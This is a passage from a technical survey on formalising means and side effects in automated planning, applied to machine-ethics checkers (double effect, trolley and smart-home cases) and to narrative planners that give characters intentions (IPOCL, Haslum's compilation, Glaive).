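Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar gap in their separate rule against causing harm, which allows a plan to cause a harm and heal it later. They suggest that the modeller add facts that become true when a harm occurs and stay true forever. This works for that rule but not for instrumental harm. If SEDATE also adds guard-was-sedated, that fact is still true at the end, but no action requires it, so striking it changes nothing and it counts as a side effect. The means is the guard's sleep, which is gone by the end. A checker can catch the harm by striking guard-was-sedated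 and the loss of guard-awake together, because the rerun then skips CARRY and the parcel stays outside.

### Preventing a harm

The goal may also be to keep something from changing. In a plain STRIPS task where only the agent's actions change the state, the empty plan achieves such a goal. For example, people who are alive at the start are still alive at the end. Prevention requires something that would otherwise harm them, such as an exogenous event. Lindner and colleagues' trolley models have this structure, since the five people are alive from the start.

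For comparison, consider a simpler, made-up case in which gas is leaking into an occupied room through an open valve. The robot's action SHUT closes the valve and, because the boiler uses the same gas, turns off the heating. After the first step, an event, GAS, kills the people if the valve is open. The goal is people-alive, and the plan is the single action SHUT.

Closing the valve is clearly a means to keeping the people alive. But no action adds people-alive, so no fact can be a means to it under the 2017 definition, even on its inclusive reading. Causal links don't make SHUT a means either. The only link to the goal is (Init, people-alive, Goal), which starts in the initial state, so no chain of links runs from SHUT to the goal. The procedure that trims a triangle table would discard SHUT as useless, although the people would die without it.

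Once the model includes the event GAS, a removal test can identify the means. If we remove the valve's closing from the effects of SHUT, GAS kills the people, so the closed valve is a means to their survival. If we instead remove the effect that turns off the heating, they survive, so the loss of heating is a side effect. Removing the whole action also shows that the plan needed it. Lindner and colleagues replace a removed action with an empty one and pad short plans with empty actions, so scheduled events still occur when the agent does nothing.

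In STRIPS terms, SHUT's only effect on the valve may be to delete valve-open. An extra true fact is harmless in plain STRIPS, but when there are events, it can trigger one that deletes a goal fact. Deleting the extra fact can then be a means to keeping the goal fact true, even when all preconditions are positive.

If a modeller leaves out the event and instead gives SHUT an additional effect, people-saved, as the goal, the closed valve no longer contributes to the goal. Striking the closed valve leaves people-saved in place, so the actual means becomes a side effect. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) criticize the corresponding shortcut for harms, in which a modeller writes a death directly into the effects of pulling a lever. They recommend modelling how the lever moves the trolley and deriving the deaths from that.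 They also criticize attributing every difference between the initial and final states to the agent, since someone else may have caused it. That comparison also fails for prevention, because the people are alive in both states and there is no difference to attribute.

Causal links can represent prevention if they also record what protects a fact. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* describes a method from UCPOP and other planners that allow an action's effects to depend on the circumstances. When such an effect threatens a link, the planner can prevent the effect by ensuring that the circumstances it depends on do not hold. In the gas example, GAS threatens the link (Init, people-alive, Goal), and the planner would require the valve to be closed when GAS occurs. SHUT meets that requirement, so recording it would connect the closed valve to the people's survival.

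Batusov and Soutchanski (2019), in *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality*, define when one action in a finished sequence protects an effect from a later action or event. They point out that an effect that already holds cannot be achieved but can be destroyed. A *threat* is an action or event in the sequence that could have made the effect false in some possible situation, although in fact the effect held before it and until the end. A *maintenance cause* is the earlier action that brought about the condition under which the effect survives the threat. In one of their examples, the effect is that at least two signals are high. Signals 1, 2 and 3 go high in turn, and then signal 1 goes low. This last step is a threat, but the effect survives because two other signals are high. Raising signal 3 brought about that condition, so it is the maintenance cause.

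In the gas example, this makes GAS the threat and SHUT the maintenance cause. The survival condition mentions the valve but not the heating, so it also picks out the right effect of SHUT. However, the threat has to be part of the actual sequence. If the modeller makes the open valve a precondition of GAS rather than a condition on its harmful effect, GAS does not occur once the robot has closed the valve, so the sequence has no threat and no maintenance cause. The effect-deletion test gives the same answer for both models because GAS becomes possible again in the rerun.

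Not every counterfactual definition covers prevention. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, remove the opening part of a history and skip any later actions that have become impossible, much as Lindner and colleagues do. But they require the goal to be false at the start, so their definition does not apply to people who were alive all along, or to the coke that the robot has to replace.

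The two-routes problem also arises here, because safety measures often come in pairs. If the robot closes the valve and opens a window, and either would have been enough, the effect-deletion test counts neither as a means to keeping the people alive. Sarmiento and colleagues consider redundant causes of harm, such as two factories that pollute a lake at the same time when either discharge alone would have made the water undrinkable. They count both as causes, using a definition based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. A similar test could count both the closed valve and the open window as means.

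## Double effect and the trolley cases

The doctrine of double effect sets several conditions on an action, and only one of them is about means. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the New Catholic Encyclopedia, that condition requires the action itself, not the bad effect, to produce the good effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into formal clauses in 2017, and Lindner and colleagues did so for whole plans in 2019. Both versions rely on utilities, numbers that a modeller assigns to facts, with negative numbers for bad facts. Only the row in bold needs a definition of means.

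| Condition | 2017 clauses | 2019 clauses (Definition 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act is acceptable in itself | F1: the action is not forbidden | 1: no action in the plan has negative utility |
| The agent intends something good | F3a: it intends at least one good effect | 2: at least one goal fact has positive utility |
| The agent intends nothing bad | F3b: it intends no bad effect | 3: no goal fact has negative utility |
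| **Harm is not a means** | **F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one** | **4: no harm in the final state is a means to a goal fact** |
| The good outweighs the bad | F2: the action's net utility exceeds a threshold γ | 5: the utilities of all facts in the final state add up to more than zero |
| The agent would rather not have to act | F5: left out | none |

Clause 4 of the 2019 version also stands alone as the no-instrumental-harm principle (Definition 6). It uses the effect-deletion test to decide what counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out F5 because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is computationally hard.

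Definition 7 has two weaknesses unrelated to means. First, the traditional doctrine requires the agent to get the good effect without the bad one if possible, but neither formal version rules out a plan when a less harmful one is available. A plan that sends a trolley onto a track with one man could satisfy all five clauses of Definition 7 even if the trolley could go onto an empty track. Second, clause 5 counts facts that the plan did not affect. Suppose the model includes ten people in another town, each alive and worth 1. Diverting a trolley from one person onto five would then leave a total of 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, and the plan would pass. F2 avoids this second problem because it counts only what the action starts or ends.

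### The 2017 simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their clauses on two scenarios from a 2007 experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues. In both, a trolley is rolling towards two people, P1 and P2, at positions 4 and 5 on track 1. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3.

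| | Switch | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulae | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | holds | fails |

Their theorem prover confirmed F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios in a total of 0.57 seconds. The scenarios differ only in F4, so the means relation alone explains why the program permits the switch and forbids the push.

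F2 also holds in both cases, though this depends on how it is interpreted. Each dead person has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Neither action brings anyone back to life, so the net utility can exceed 0.5 only if the two deaths that the action prevents count as facts that it ends. The net utility is then +1, because the action causes one death and prevents two.

F4 uses the logical operator that removes objects, not the planner definition based on preconditions and order. The paper does not show step by step how the operator distinguishes the scenarios, but the names of the actions suggest an explanation. The term for pushing includes P3, the track and the position, while the term for switching includes only the trolley and the two tracks. To test whether P3's death is a means, the operator drops every formula that mentions P3. In the second scenario this removes the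 push, so the trolley hits P1 and P2. In the first scenario the switch remains, so they survive. The operator would therefore count any harm to P3, even a torn coat, as a means in the second scenario.

### The switch and the footbridge as planning tasks

The 2019 models have five people on the track and use SAS+ variables. In both, the goal is men=alive, which is true from the start.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
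| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | man=alive, men=alive, tram=start, lever=right | man=onBridge, men=alive |
| Action | *pull* moves the lever to the other side | *push* requires man=onBridge and sets man=deadOnTrack |
| Event *advance* | time 1: the tram takes the track that the lever selects; time 2: it kills whoever is there | time 1: if man=onBridge, it sets men=dead |
| Utilities of the five | alive 5, dead −5 | alive 5, dead −5 |
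| Utilities of the one | alive 1, dead −1 | onBridge 1, deadOnTrack −1 |
| Utility of the action | 0 | −1 |

In the switch case, the harm is man=dead. If we remove this effect, the tram still takes the left track and the five still survive, so the death is not a means. In the footbridge case, the harm is man=deadOnTrack. If we remove this effect from *push*, the man stays on the bridge, *advance* kills the five, and the goal fails, so his death is a means to their survival.

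Both plans end with a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4, so both satisfy clause 5. Pulling the lever also satisfies the other four clauses. Pushing the man violates clause 4, and it violates clause 1 because the modeller gave *push* a negative utility. It would therefore be forbidden even without a definition of means. If we set the utility of *push* to 0, pushing the man still violates clause 4, so the means relation is enough to rule it out, as it was in the 2017 simulations.

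Other principles in the 2019 paper give the same verdict in both cases. The utilitarian principle permits both actions because each leads to the best reachable state. The do-no-harm principle forbids both because the one man would not die if the action were left out. A principle based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids both actions and also forbids doing nothing, because each option allows a harm that another option would prevent.

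The wording of the 2019 test has a gap, though it does not affect these two verdicts. The test removes effects only from the actions *in the plan*, but the death in the switch case is an effect of *advance*, which is an event, so read literally, the test has nothing to remove there. The preliminary definition in the 2018 workshop paper by Lindner and colleagues also explicitly covered effects of events.

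The difference matters in a variant of the terror bomber case invented for this report. The action BOMB only makes a bomb fall. One event kills the civilians when the bomb lands, and another ends the war if they are dead. No action in the plan produces the deaths, so under the 2019 wording they cannot be a means, and the checker permits the plan. If the test can also remove the effects of events, the war continues when the deaths are removed, so they count as a means. The literal wording works worst for modellers who derive deaths from physical events instead of writing them into actions. From here on, the test includes events.

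### What the three definitions say

The precondition-and-order definition and the chain of causal links cannot be applied to the 2019 models, because no action or event makes men=alive true. A fairer comparison needs models in which an event brings about the rescue. In the second switch model, PULL adds trolley-on-side-track. One event that requires this fact adds man-dead, and another adds five-safe. In the second footbridge model, PUSH adds man-dead-on-track, and an event that requires this fact stops the trolley and adds five-safe. The table treats events as steps and shows whether the one man's death is a means to saving the five. Only the effect-deletion verdicts on the 2019 models come from the published work.

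| Case | Precondition and order, strict | Precondition and order, inclusive | Chain of causal links | Effect deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch, 2019 model | no | no | no | no |
| Footbridge, 2019 model | no | no | no | yes |
| Switch, second model | no | no | no | no |
| Footbridge, second model | no | yes | yes | yes |

Most people would answer "no" for the switch and "yes" for the footbridge. Only effect deletion gives those answers in both pairs of models. The correct answers for the switch are weak evidence for any definition, since one under which no effect is ever a means would also give them.

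### "On the track" and "dead"

The footbridge verdict depends on the single value deadOnTrack, which combines the man's position with his death. Suppose we use two variables instead, one for his place (bridge or track) and one for his health (alive or dead). *Push* sets place=track and health=dead, and *advance* kills the five if place=bridge.

If we remove health=dead, the man is alive on the track, *advance* does not kill the five, and the goal still holds, so his death is now a side effect. His being on the track is still a means, but it has no negative utility, so Definition 6 permits the plan. Definition 7 also permits it if *push* has a utility of 0. The other definitions give the same answer when we split man-dead-on-track in the second model and let the trolley's stopping require only man-on-track. The split is reasonable because a heavy body stops a trolley whether or not the person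 is alive.

Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some harms are so close to an agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of the means or only accompany it. The entry compares an abortion that saves the mother's life with a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer. The doctrine is supposed to distinguish the two cases, but one can describe the fetus's death as a side effect in both or as part of the means in both. According to the entry, no clear resolution has emerged. Jonathan Bennett raised the same difficulty for the terror bomber in a lecture published in 1981, arguing that the enemy would surrender even if the civilians only seemed dead until the war ended.

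One reply is to treat close facts as a single fact, which for a planner requires a rule for closeness. An obvious rule is to merge facts that are true in exactly the same reachable states, as place=track and health=dead are in the split model. This restores the footbridge verdict but makes the tactical bombing impermissible. The bombing destroys the factory and kills the civilians in the same step, so the rule merges those two facts as well, and the deaths become a means to winning the war. The rule also fails in the footbridge case if the model includes a state in which the man is on the track but the trolley has not yet hit him.

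Warren Quinn calls agency *direct* if the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The harm itself need not serve that purpose. The man on the footbridge is a victim of direct agency because the plan uses his body to stop the trolley, but the man on the side track is not, because the plan would work just as well without him.

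Quinn's distinction yields a test for plans, though he did not propose one. A harm to a person is direct if some fact about that person is a means to an end and striking out that fact also prevents the harm. In the footbridge case, the test needs a model in which the man dies because the trolley hits him on the track. Striking out place=track then leaves him alive on the bridge and the five dead, so his death is direct. In the switch case, the means are the positions of the lever and the trolley. Neither is a fact about the man who dies, so the test does not count his death as direct.

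The 2017 operator approximates this distinction by removing the victim. It therefore still forbids the push after we split the fact, because "on the track" and "dead" are both about P3. But it gave the wrong answer about the annoyed porter at the gate, which the test based on Quinn's distinction gets right. The porter's unlocking the gate is a means, but removing the unlocking leaves him just as annoyed, so the annoyance is not a direct harm. However, the test requires someone to label which person each fact is about, and a STRIPS task has no such labels.

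Quinn's account also has difficult cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his body to shield his comrades and dies. This is direct agency, yet people admire it, and double effect is supposed to explain why it is permissible. Shelly Kagan adds that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Quinn held that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, not that it is always wrong.

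One could also accept that the death is a side effect and forbid pushing on other grounds, as clause 1 does. The means clause is then unnecessary for the case it was supposed to explain. Some critics of double effect would welcome that result, since they think more specific moral principles are enough to explain which acts are permissible.

The choice between one fact and two may also reflect the modeller's prior moral judgment. Joshua Knobe's experiments showed that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional if they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Readers may say that this person intended the death, but deny it when the same diversion saves five people. Once the model is fixed, this bias cannot affect the effect-deletion test. The workman's death is a side effect in both cases, and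 clause 5 rules out exchanging a life for a flower. But someone who disapproves of pushing may be more inclined to write deadOnTrack as one value when building the model.

Philosophers also disagree about the trolley verdicts. Some take the contrasting intuitions as evidence that people implicitly follow double effect. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the cases famous, argued in 2008 that a bystander should not divert the trolley. Others doubt that double effect explains why diverting it is permissible.

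### Harms undone before the end

Definition 6 covers only harms that are true in the final state, so it permits the plan that sedates a guard and wakes him once the parcel is past. The lasting harm facts that Lindner and colleagues suggest for their do-no-harm principle are not enough on their own to rule out such plans.

A more direct change, which they do not discuss, is to examine every harm that is true at any point in the plan. The guard is asleep after SEDATE, and striking that effect leaves the parcel outside, so the amended rule forbids the plan.

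Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, similarly suggests that the do-no-harm principle should forbid temporary harms that the agent could have avoided. He finds it unintuitive to permit them. Forbidding them would also speed up planning, because a planner could abandon a partial plan as soon as it caused such a harm.

However, a ban on all temporary instrumental harm would stop a surgical robot from making an incision that later heals. The Stanford entry treats surgeons' amputating limbs to save lives and a dentist's probing for the painful tooth as acceptable uses of harm. The original Definition 6 permits the incision if it has healed by the end of the plan, but forbids the amputation. So whether it permits an instrumental harm depends on whether the harm lasts, not on whether using it is wrong.

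### The smart home that would not evacuate

A rule against instrumental harm can also forbid a rescue because of a trivial harm. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home whose control program, Juno, applied the principle of double effect when responding to a fire at night. People can leave the house only if they can see, and in the dark they can see only if the lights are on. The people's safety has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because they consume electricity.

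Juno tests whether one fact causes another by making the first false and checking whether the second becomes false too. If the lights are off, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Having the lights on, which has negative utility, is therefore a means to safety, so the program forbids turning them on. By day, people can see without the lights, so this reason for forbidding the action no longer applies.

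In the STRIPS version of the task, SWITCH-ON adds lights-on, and EVACUATE requires lights-on and adds people-safe. The inclusive 2017 definition, the chain of causal links and the effect-deletion test all correctly classify the light as a means to safety. The definition of means is therefore not at fault here, and either the utilities or the moral rule must change.

Juno's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights being on would then have a utility of 0, and the electricity used would have a utility of −1. Removing electricity-used would still leave the lights on, so the electricity use would be a side effect and the house could evacuate.

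Here the modeller splits a bad fact into a useful part and a harmful part, which is also how the death on the footbridge became a side effect. Anyone who accepts the split for the lights needs a reason to reject it for the man on the track. The split is also physically doubtful, because using electricity produces the light, and a model with that order would make the cost a means again. The electricity *bill* does come later, so attaching the −1 to the bill would be safer.

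The published example has a further problem that the paper does not mention. Another of Juno's conditions requires every intended consequence to have a utility of at least zero. The model lists lights-on, which has a utility of −1, as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, so this condition also forbids the action. Moving the −1 to a separate, unintended fact solves both problems.

The rule could instead apply only to serious harms such as killing. The doctrine has traditionally been about such harms. But a numerical cutoff would not work with the published utilities, because the death on the footbridge and the lights in the house both have a utility of −1. The modeller would have to rescale the numbers or mark separately which facts are serious harms.

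Another possibility is to permit instrumental harm when the benefit is large enough, in line with Quinn's view. Suppose we multiply a harm by a weight when it is a means, and permit the plan only if the benefit exceeds the weighted harm. In the house case, the benefit is 10 and the unweighted harm is 1. In the footbridge case, if each life counts as 1, the benefit is 5 and the unweighted harm is 1. Any weight of at least 5 but less than 10 permits the evacuation and forbids the push. It would also permit pushing one man to save ten, which defenders of an absolute prohibition would reject.

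Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect offers a different exception. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, the doctrine permits harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. This exception would not apply in the model of the house, because the lights' being on is intended there.

Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and they think many people would miss the consequence. They recommend also checking the system's decisions in specific situations, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night.

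### Explaining verdicts and finding permissible plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, built a system that compares a plan with an alternative the user suggests. In their example, a care robot is trying to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will scrap it if he does not stay healthy. If the robot plans to lie, a user can ask why it does not beg. The system changes the planning task so that the plan must include begging and cannot include lying, runs the planner again and checks both plans against a chosen ethical principle. It then reports that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the plan to beg is permissible because begging is not bad.

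To find reasons, the system writes the ethical principle as a logical formula and looks for facts that are sufficient, necessary or both for the formula to be true or false. For the plan that involves lying, "lying is bad" is both. In the 2019 footbridge model, the badness of pushing and the use of the death as a means are each sufficient to make the plan impermissible, but neither is necessary. If an explanation gave only one of them, a user might think that correcting it would make the plan permissible. The system also can't offer an alternative plan, because only *push* achieves the goal. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested whether users find such explanations helpful.

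After a checker rejects a plan, a robot still needs an acceptable one. Benninger modified the planner Fast Downward to search for plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. The modified planner penalizes partial plans for avoidable harms, which steers the search away from such plans, and it checks every candidate plan before accepting it. He tested several versions on four puzzles in which a player pushes crates and can run over a cat or leave a crate in front of a train.

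| Puzzle | Steps in the ordinary plan | Steps in the permissible plan | Fastest search for a permissible plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.002 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.035 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.168 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 743.72 s |

The ordinary planner took at most 0.006 seconds on any puzzle. The fourth puzzle is so slow because it includes a train crash that nobody can prevent, so almost every state contains a harm, and the planner has to check whether the player caused it. For a plan of 22 steps, there are 2²² = 4,194,304 ways to leave out steps, including leaving out none. Three of the five versions that Benninger tested ran out of time after an hour.

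He left the no-instrumental-harm principle for future work, and it may need a different search method. Under the do-no-harm principle, a planner can often reject a bad plan quickly by comparing it with doing nothing. This shortcut doesn't work for instrumental harm, because the planner has to remove effects while keeping the actions.

Benninger also found that the way a modeller writes an action can change a moral verdict. In his main model, each move names the square where it starts. If the checker leaves out one move, the player is on the wrong square for the next, so the checker skips that one too and may miss a way to avoid the harm. Rewriting the moves as "go right" or "go up" corrected this on a small test puzzle, but translating the model into SAS+ then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. He therefore ran the four puzzles with the original moves.

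## Story planners that require characters to act on intentions

A moral checker examines the plan of one agent with one goal. A story planner chooses actions for several characters to reach an ending set by the author, which may not be a goal of any character. An ordinary STRIPS-style planner can do this, but its characters do things they have no reason to do. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young 2014, first published in 2010) gives the example of a story that must end with a king dead and a princess locked in a tower. In one valid plan, the princess kills the king and then locks herself in. Both actions help produce the author's ending, but readers will wonder why she took them.

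Forbidding princesses to kill kings would also exclude good stories, such as one in which a king attacks a princess first. A heuristic that favours believable plans is not reliable either, because the planner may still find a short, unmotivated plan first. Riedl and Young therefore changed the definition of a complete plan.

### Frames of commitment

Their planner, IPOCL, extends planners like SNLP, which record causal links as they add steps. In IPOCL's input, the modeller either names an action's actors, the characters who perform it intentionally, or marks the action as a *happening*, such as an accident, which needs no intention. Unlike the exogenous events in the trolley models, a happening occurs only if the planner includes it. Some actions have an effect of the form intends(c, g), which means that character c now has a reason to pursue the fact g. For example, when a king orders a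 knight to fetch a lamp, the knight intends the king to have it.

A *frame of commitment* groups the actions by which one character pursues one goal. It consists of:

- a character c and a fact g that c intends;
- a final step, performed by c, that makes g true;
- any earlier actions by c that belong to the same pursuit of g.

A *motivating step* must add intends(c, g) before any action in the frame takes place, unless the initial state already contains it. A plan is complete if it works in the ordinary sense and every action either belongs to a frame or is a happening. Riedl and Young call any other action an *orphan*. If orphans remain at the end, the planner backtracks.

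Causal links determine which actions may join a frame. If action B is in a character's frame and an earlier action A by the same character supplies one of B's preconditions, A becomes a candidate for the frame. If the planner adds A, it then considers the actions that supply A's preconditions, and so on backwards. One action can belong to several frames.

An action can also join one character's frame through another character's frame. In one of Riedl and Young's examples, the author wants the President to be corrupt, so the planner adds a bribe by the Villain. The bribe requires money, which the Villain gets by coercing the Hero into handing it over. The coercion joins the Villain's frame because it motivates the Hero's frame, whose final step supplies the money, even though the coercion itself supplies no precondition of the bribe.

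The bribe has four effects: the President is corrupt, the Villain controls him, the President has the money and the Villain no longer has it. The planner picks control over the President as the Villain's goal. The corruption is then an end for the author but a side effect for the Villain. Riedl and Young note that the planner could equally have picked the corruption as the Villain's goal. The actions and the links between them would have been the same, so they do not determine which goal the Villain had.

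The written definition of a frame requires the other actions to come before the final step, but not to contribute to it. Haslum pointed out in *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning* (2012) that an unrelated action could therefore enter a frame just by coming earlier. The 2017 definition of a means has the same flaw when it relies on order. IPOCL itself avoids the problem because it admits actions only through links. Haslum's restated definition explicitly requires a path of causal or motivational links from every action in the frame to the final step. A motivational link runs from a motivating step to each action in the frame it motivates.

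### A thief who wakes the guard

The following story, which is not from any of the papers, shows how the rule works. The thief intends has-painting from the start, and no action gives him any other goal. The author wants the story to end with has-painting and guard-awake.

| Action | Actor | Preconditions | Additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPEN | thief | none | door-open |
| TAKE | thief | door-open | has-painting |
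| SHOUT | thief | none | guard-awake |

An ordinary planner can return OPEN, TAKE, SHOUT. The shout helps the author, but it does nothing for a thief who wants a painting.

In IPOCL, TAKE is the final step of the thief's frame, and OPEN belongs to the same frame because the open door is a precondition of TAKE. SHOUT satisfies no precondition of either action. It could be the final step of a second frame with the goal guard-awake, but nothing gives the thief that goal. SHOUT remains an orphan, so the story has no complete plan. If SHOUT came first, it would belong to the frame under the written definition because it precedes TAKE, but the link rule would still exclude it.

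The author can repair the story by adding a happening that wakes the guard, such as a cat knocking over a vase. The author can instead give the door noisy hinges, so that OPEN adds both door-open and guard-awake. The plan OPEN, TAKE is then complete. OPEN belongs to the thief's frame because it opens the door. Waking the guard is a side effect for the thief but one of the author's ends, so "means" and "side effect" must be defined relative to someone's goal.

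### Haslum's compilation

Haslum showed that an ordinary planner can find such stories without any change to the planner. His method, a *compilation*, rewrites the story task as a classical planning task. It replaces each character action with several versions. Each version names one of the actor's intentions and one *chosen effect* that is supposed to serve it. Three kinds of facts keep track of these choices:

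| Fact | Role in the compiled task |
| --- | --- |
| intends(c, g) | a precondition of every version in which c acts for the goal g |
| justified(f, I) | true at the start and required at the end; false while f still has to be used for intention I |
| delegated(c, f) | true while c is responsible for bringing about f for another character |

If the chosen effect is the intended goal, no later action has to use it. Otherwise the action deletes justified(f, I), where f is the chosen effect and I is the intention. Only an action by the same character, with the same intention and with f as a precondition, can make justified(f, I) true again. Since the compiled goal requires all the justified facts, the plan cannot end until such an action occurs.

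In the theft story, let I be the thief's intention to have the painting:

| Version of the action | Justified fact deleted | Justified fact restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPEN, for door-open | justified(door-open, I) | none |
| TAKE, for has-painting | none | justified(door-open, I) |
| SHOUT, for guard-awake | justified(guard-awake, I) | none |

No action requires guard-awake, so nothing can restore the fact that SHOUT deletes, and the goal cannot be reached. Another version of SHOUT has waking the guard as the thief's intention, but it cannot be used because its precondition intends(thief, guard-awake) is never true. With the noisy door, the version of OPEN chosen for door-open works, but the version chosen for guard-awake fails. The compiled plan therefore records which effect the thief used.

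If the chosen effect is that another character intends to make some fact true, that fact becomes both unjustified and delegated. When King Jafar orders the knight Aladdin to get him a magic lamp, nobody else may get Jafar the lamp or delegate the same goal until Aladdin has delivered it. Jafar must then use the lamp for the purpose that explained his order. A character cannot delegate a goal that he intends himself, because he must perform the final step. Haslum attributes this restriction to Riedl and Young's definition and notes that a small change to the compilation would lift it.

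Haslum proves that every plan for the compiled task meets the restated definition if actions cannot occur when their effects already hold. For example, a character could not open a door that was already open. One can rewrite actions that don't meet this condition so that they do, but the number of versions of each action grows exponentially with the number of effects concerned.

Both methods solved a story based on *Aladdin*, which must end with Jafar married to Jasmine and a genie dead. IPOCL took about 12.3 hours with a heuristic written for this story, and ran out of memory with only a general one. Haslum's classical planner took about 45 seconds, nearly 1,000 times faster, and the compilation added less than a second. However, IPOCL spent about 11.6 hours on garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory. Excluding that time, it took about 42 minutes, or about 56 times as long as Haslum's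 planner. The runs also used different software, so neither ratio measures the benefit of the compilation alone. Haslum's method also slows down on larger tasks. It took nearly 30 minutes when the story had three more actions and a few more items, none of them relevant to the ending.

### Characters whose plans fail

In IPOCL and in Haslum's compilation, every pursuit of a goal succeeds. Riedl and Young acknowledge that a hero therefore cannot defeat a villain unless the villain achieves his goal first. Haslum also describes a simpler compilation, in which characters adopt the preconditions of intended actions as further intentions. In this version, what an action achieves can differ from the character's purpose. Suppose Aladdin plans to kill a dragon to get its lamp, and a thief steals the lamp while Aladdin is on his way. Aladdin must still kill the dragon, because the story cannot end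 while he has an unfulfilled intention.

*A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level* (Ware, Young and colleagues, 2014) allows characters to fail by keeping actions in the plan that a character intended but never carried out. In its example, a snake bites a rancher's son, and the rancher steals medicine to heal him. The sheriff shoots the rancher, and the shopkeeper takes the medicine back. The rancher never heals his son, but the plan includes the healing because it explains the theft. Ware and colleagues define a conflict as a threat to a causal link in a character's plan, where either the threatening action or the action that needs the link does not occur. An unexecuted action may never supply a precondition of an executed one, so the story can still be carried out without the unexecuted actions.

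Ware and Young's (2014) planner, *Glaive*, does something similar while searching forward from the initial state. An action needs an *intentional path* for each character who consents to it, meaning a chain of causal links that runs through actions the character consents to and ends in one of the character's goals. The path may lie in a different continuation of the story. In their version of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones digs up the Ark so that he can give it to the US Army, but the Nazis take it from him, open it and die. The army then takes the Ark from them. Jones never gives the Ark to the army, but he could have, and that continuation explains why he dug it up. The thief's shout would fail this test too, because no continuation uses the guard's waking to get the painting.

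In the story, Jones's having the Ark is a means to the Nazis' death, because they could not otherwise have taken it from him, but he did not dig it up to kill them. Causal links between the executed actions are therefore not enough to recover a character's purpose.

A path in Glaive also may not contain both a fact and its negation. For the robot that serves a coke and refills the fridge, this rules out the path from serving the coke, through the absence of coke, to having coke in the fridge again. Ware and Young do not discuss such repairs, and the condition does not cover all of them. If the modeller writes fridge-empty as a separate fact, the path contains no explicit negation, so it is allowed and gives the wrong answer. If one restocking action replaces both coke and juice, a path can also run from the missing coke to the new juice.

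Glaive solved the *Aladdin* story in 0.06 seconds and six of eight test stories overall. It solved four when it used the heuristic of the planner it extends.

*Sketching a Generative Model of Intention Management for Characters In Stories* (Young, 2017) bases characters' intentions on their beliefs. Each character has a plan that should work if their beliefs are correct. Young defines an effect as intended if it labels a causal link in that plan, and as a side effect otherwise. This is close to the definition of a means by chains of links, but it applies to the character's own plan instead of the finished story. It is also slightly broader, because a link counts even if it leads only to a useless action. When a character learns that a link has broken, the planner looks for a new plan for that character and drops the intention if it finds none. Young illustrates the method with an abstract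 example and leaves tests with readers for future work.

### Several jobs, one purchase

A story planner also has to explain actions that contribute to the same precondition. Farrell and Ware's *Causal Link Semantics for Narrative Planning Using Numeric Fluents* gives the example of Jessica, who paints pictures for money and then buys a television. If each painting earns $100 and the television costs $300, the third painting makes the purchase possible, but she also needs the first two. If she paints ten, linking them all to the purchase would treat it as the explanation for seven paintings she didn't need to make.

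Farrell and Ware compared ten rules for choosing the links. Each rule works backwards from the purchase. The two rules that matter most here skip any painting made when she already had enough money, and they differ in when they stop:

- *SKP/ACC* stops once the linked paintings account for the price.
- *SKP/ACC+* also adds any spending that it passes on the way back to the amount it must account for.

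Suppose Jessica paints two landscapes, pays a $100 bill, paints two more and buys the television. SKP/ACC links the last three paintings to the purchase, while SKP/ACC+ links all four. A removal test supports SKP/ACC+, because if she skipped any one of the four paintings, she would have only $200 when she went to buy the television.

To find out which rule matches human judgment, Farrell and Ware asked people why Jessica painted each picture. They recruited 78 participants and kept 20 after checking for attention and comprehension. Agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.283 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). SKP/ACC tied for the highest score and won the tie because it left fewer actions unexplained. Farrell and Ware still like SKP/ACC+ because it accounts for spending and gives the planner more ways to explain an action.

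Their rules are for quantities, but one can also apply the skipping rule to the lamp and the candle. Whichever the robot lights first is then linked to seeing the object, because the room is already lit when the robot lights the other. This rule depends on the order, as the backward walk for causal links does, but it suits a story better because a character who lights a candle in a bright room needs some other reason, such as decoration.

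### Intentions for an audience

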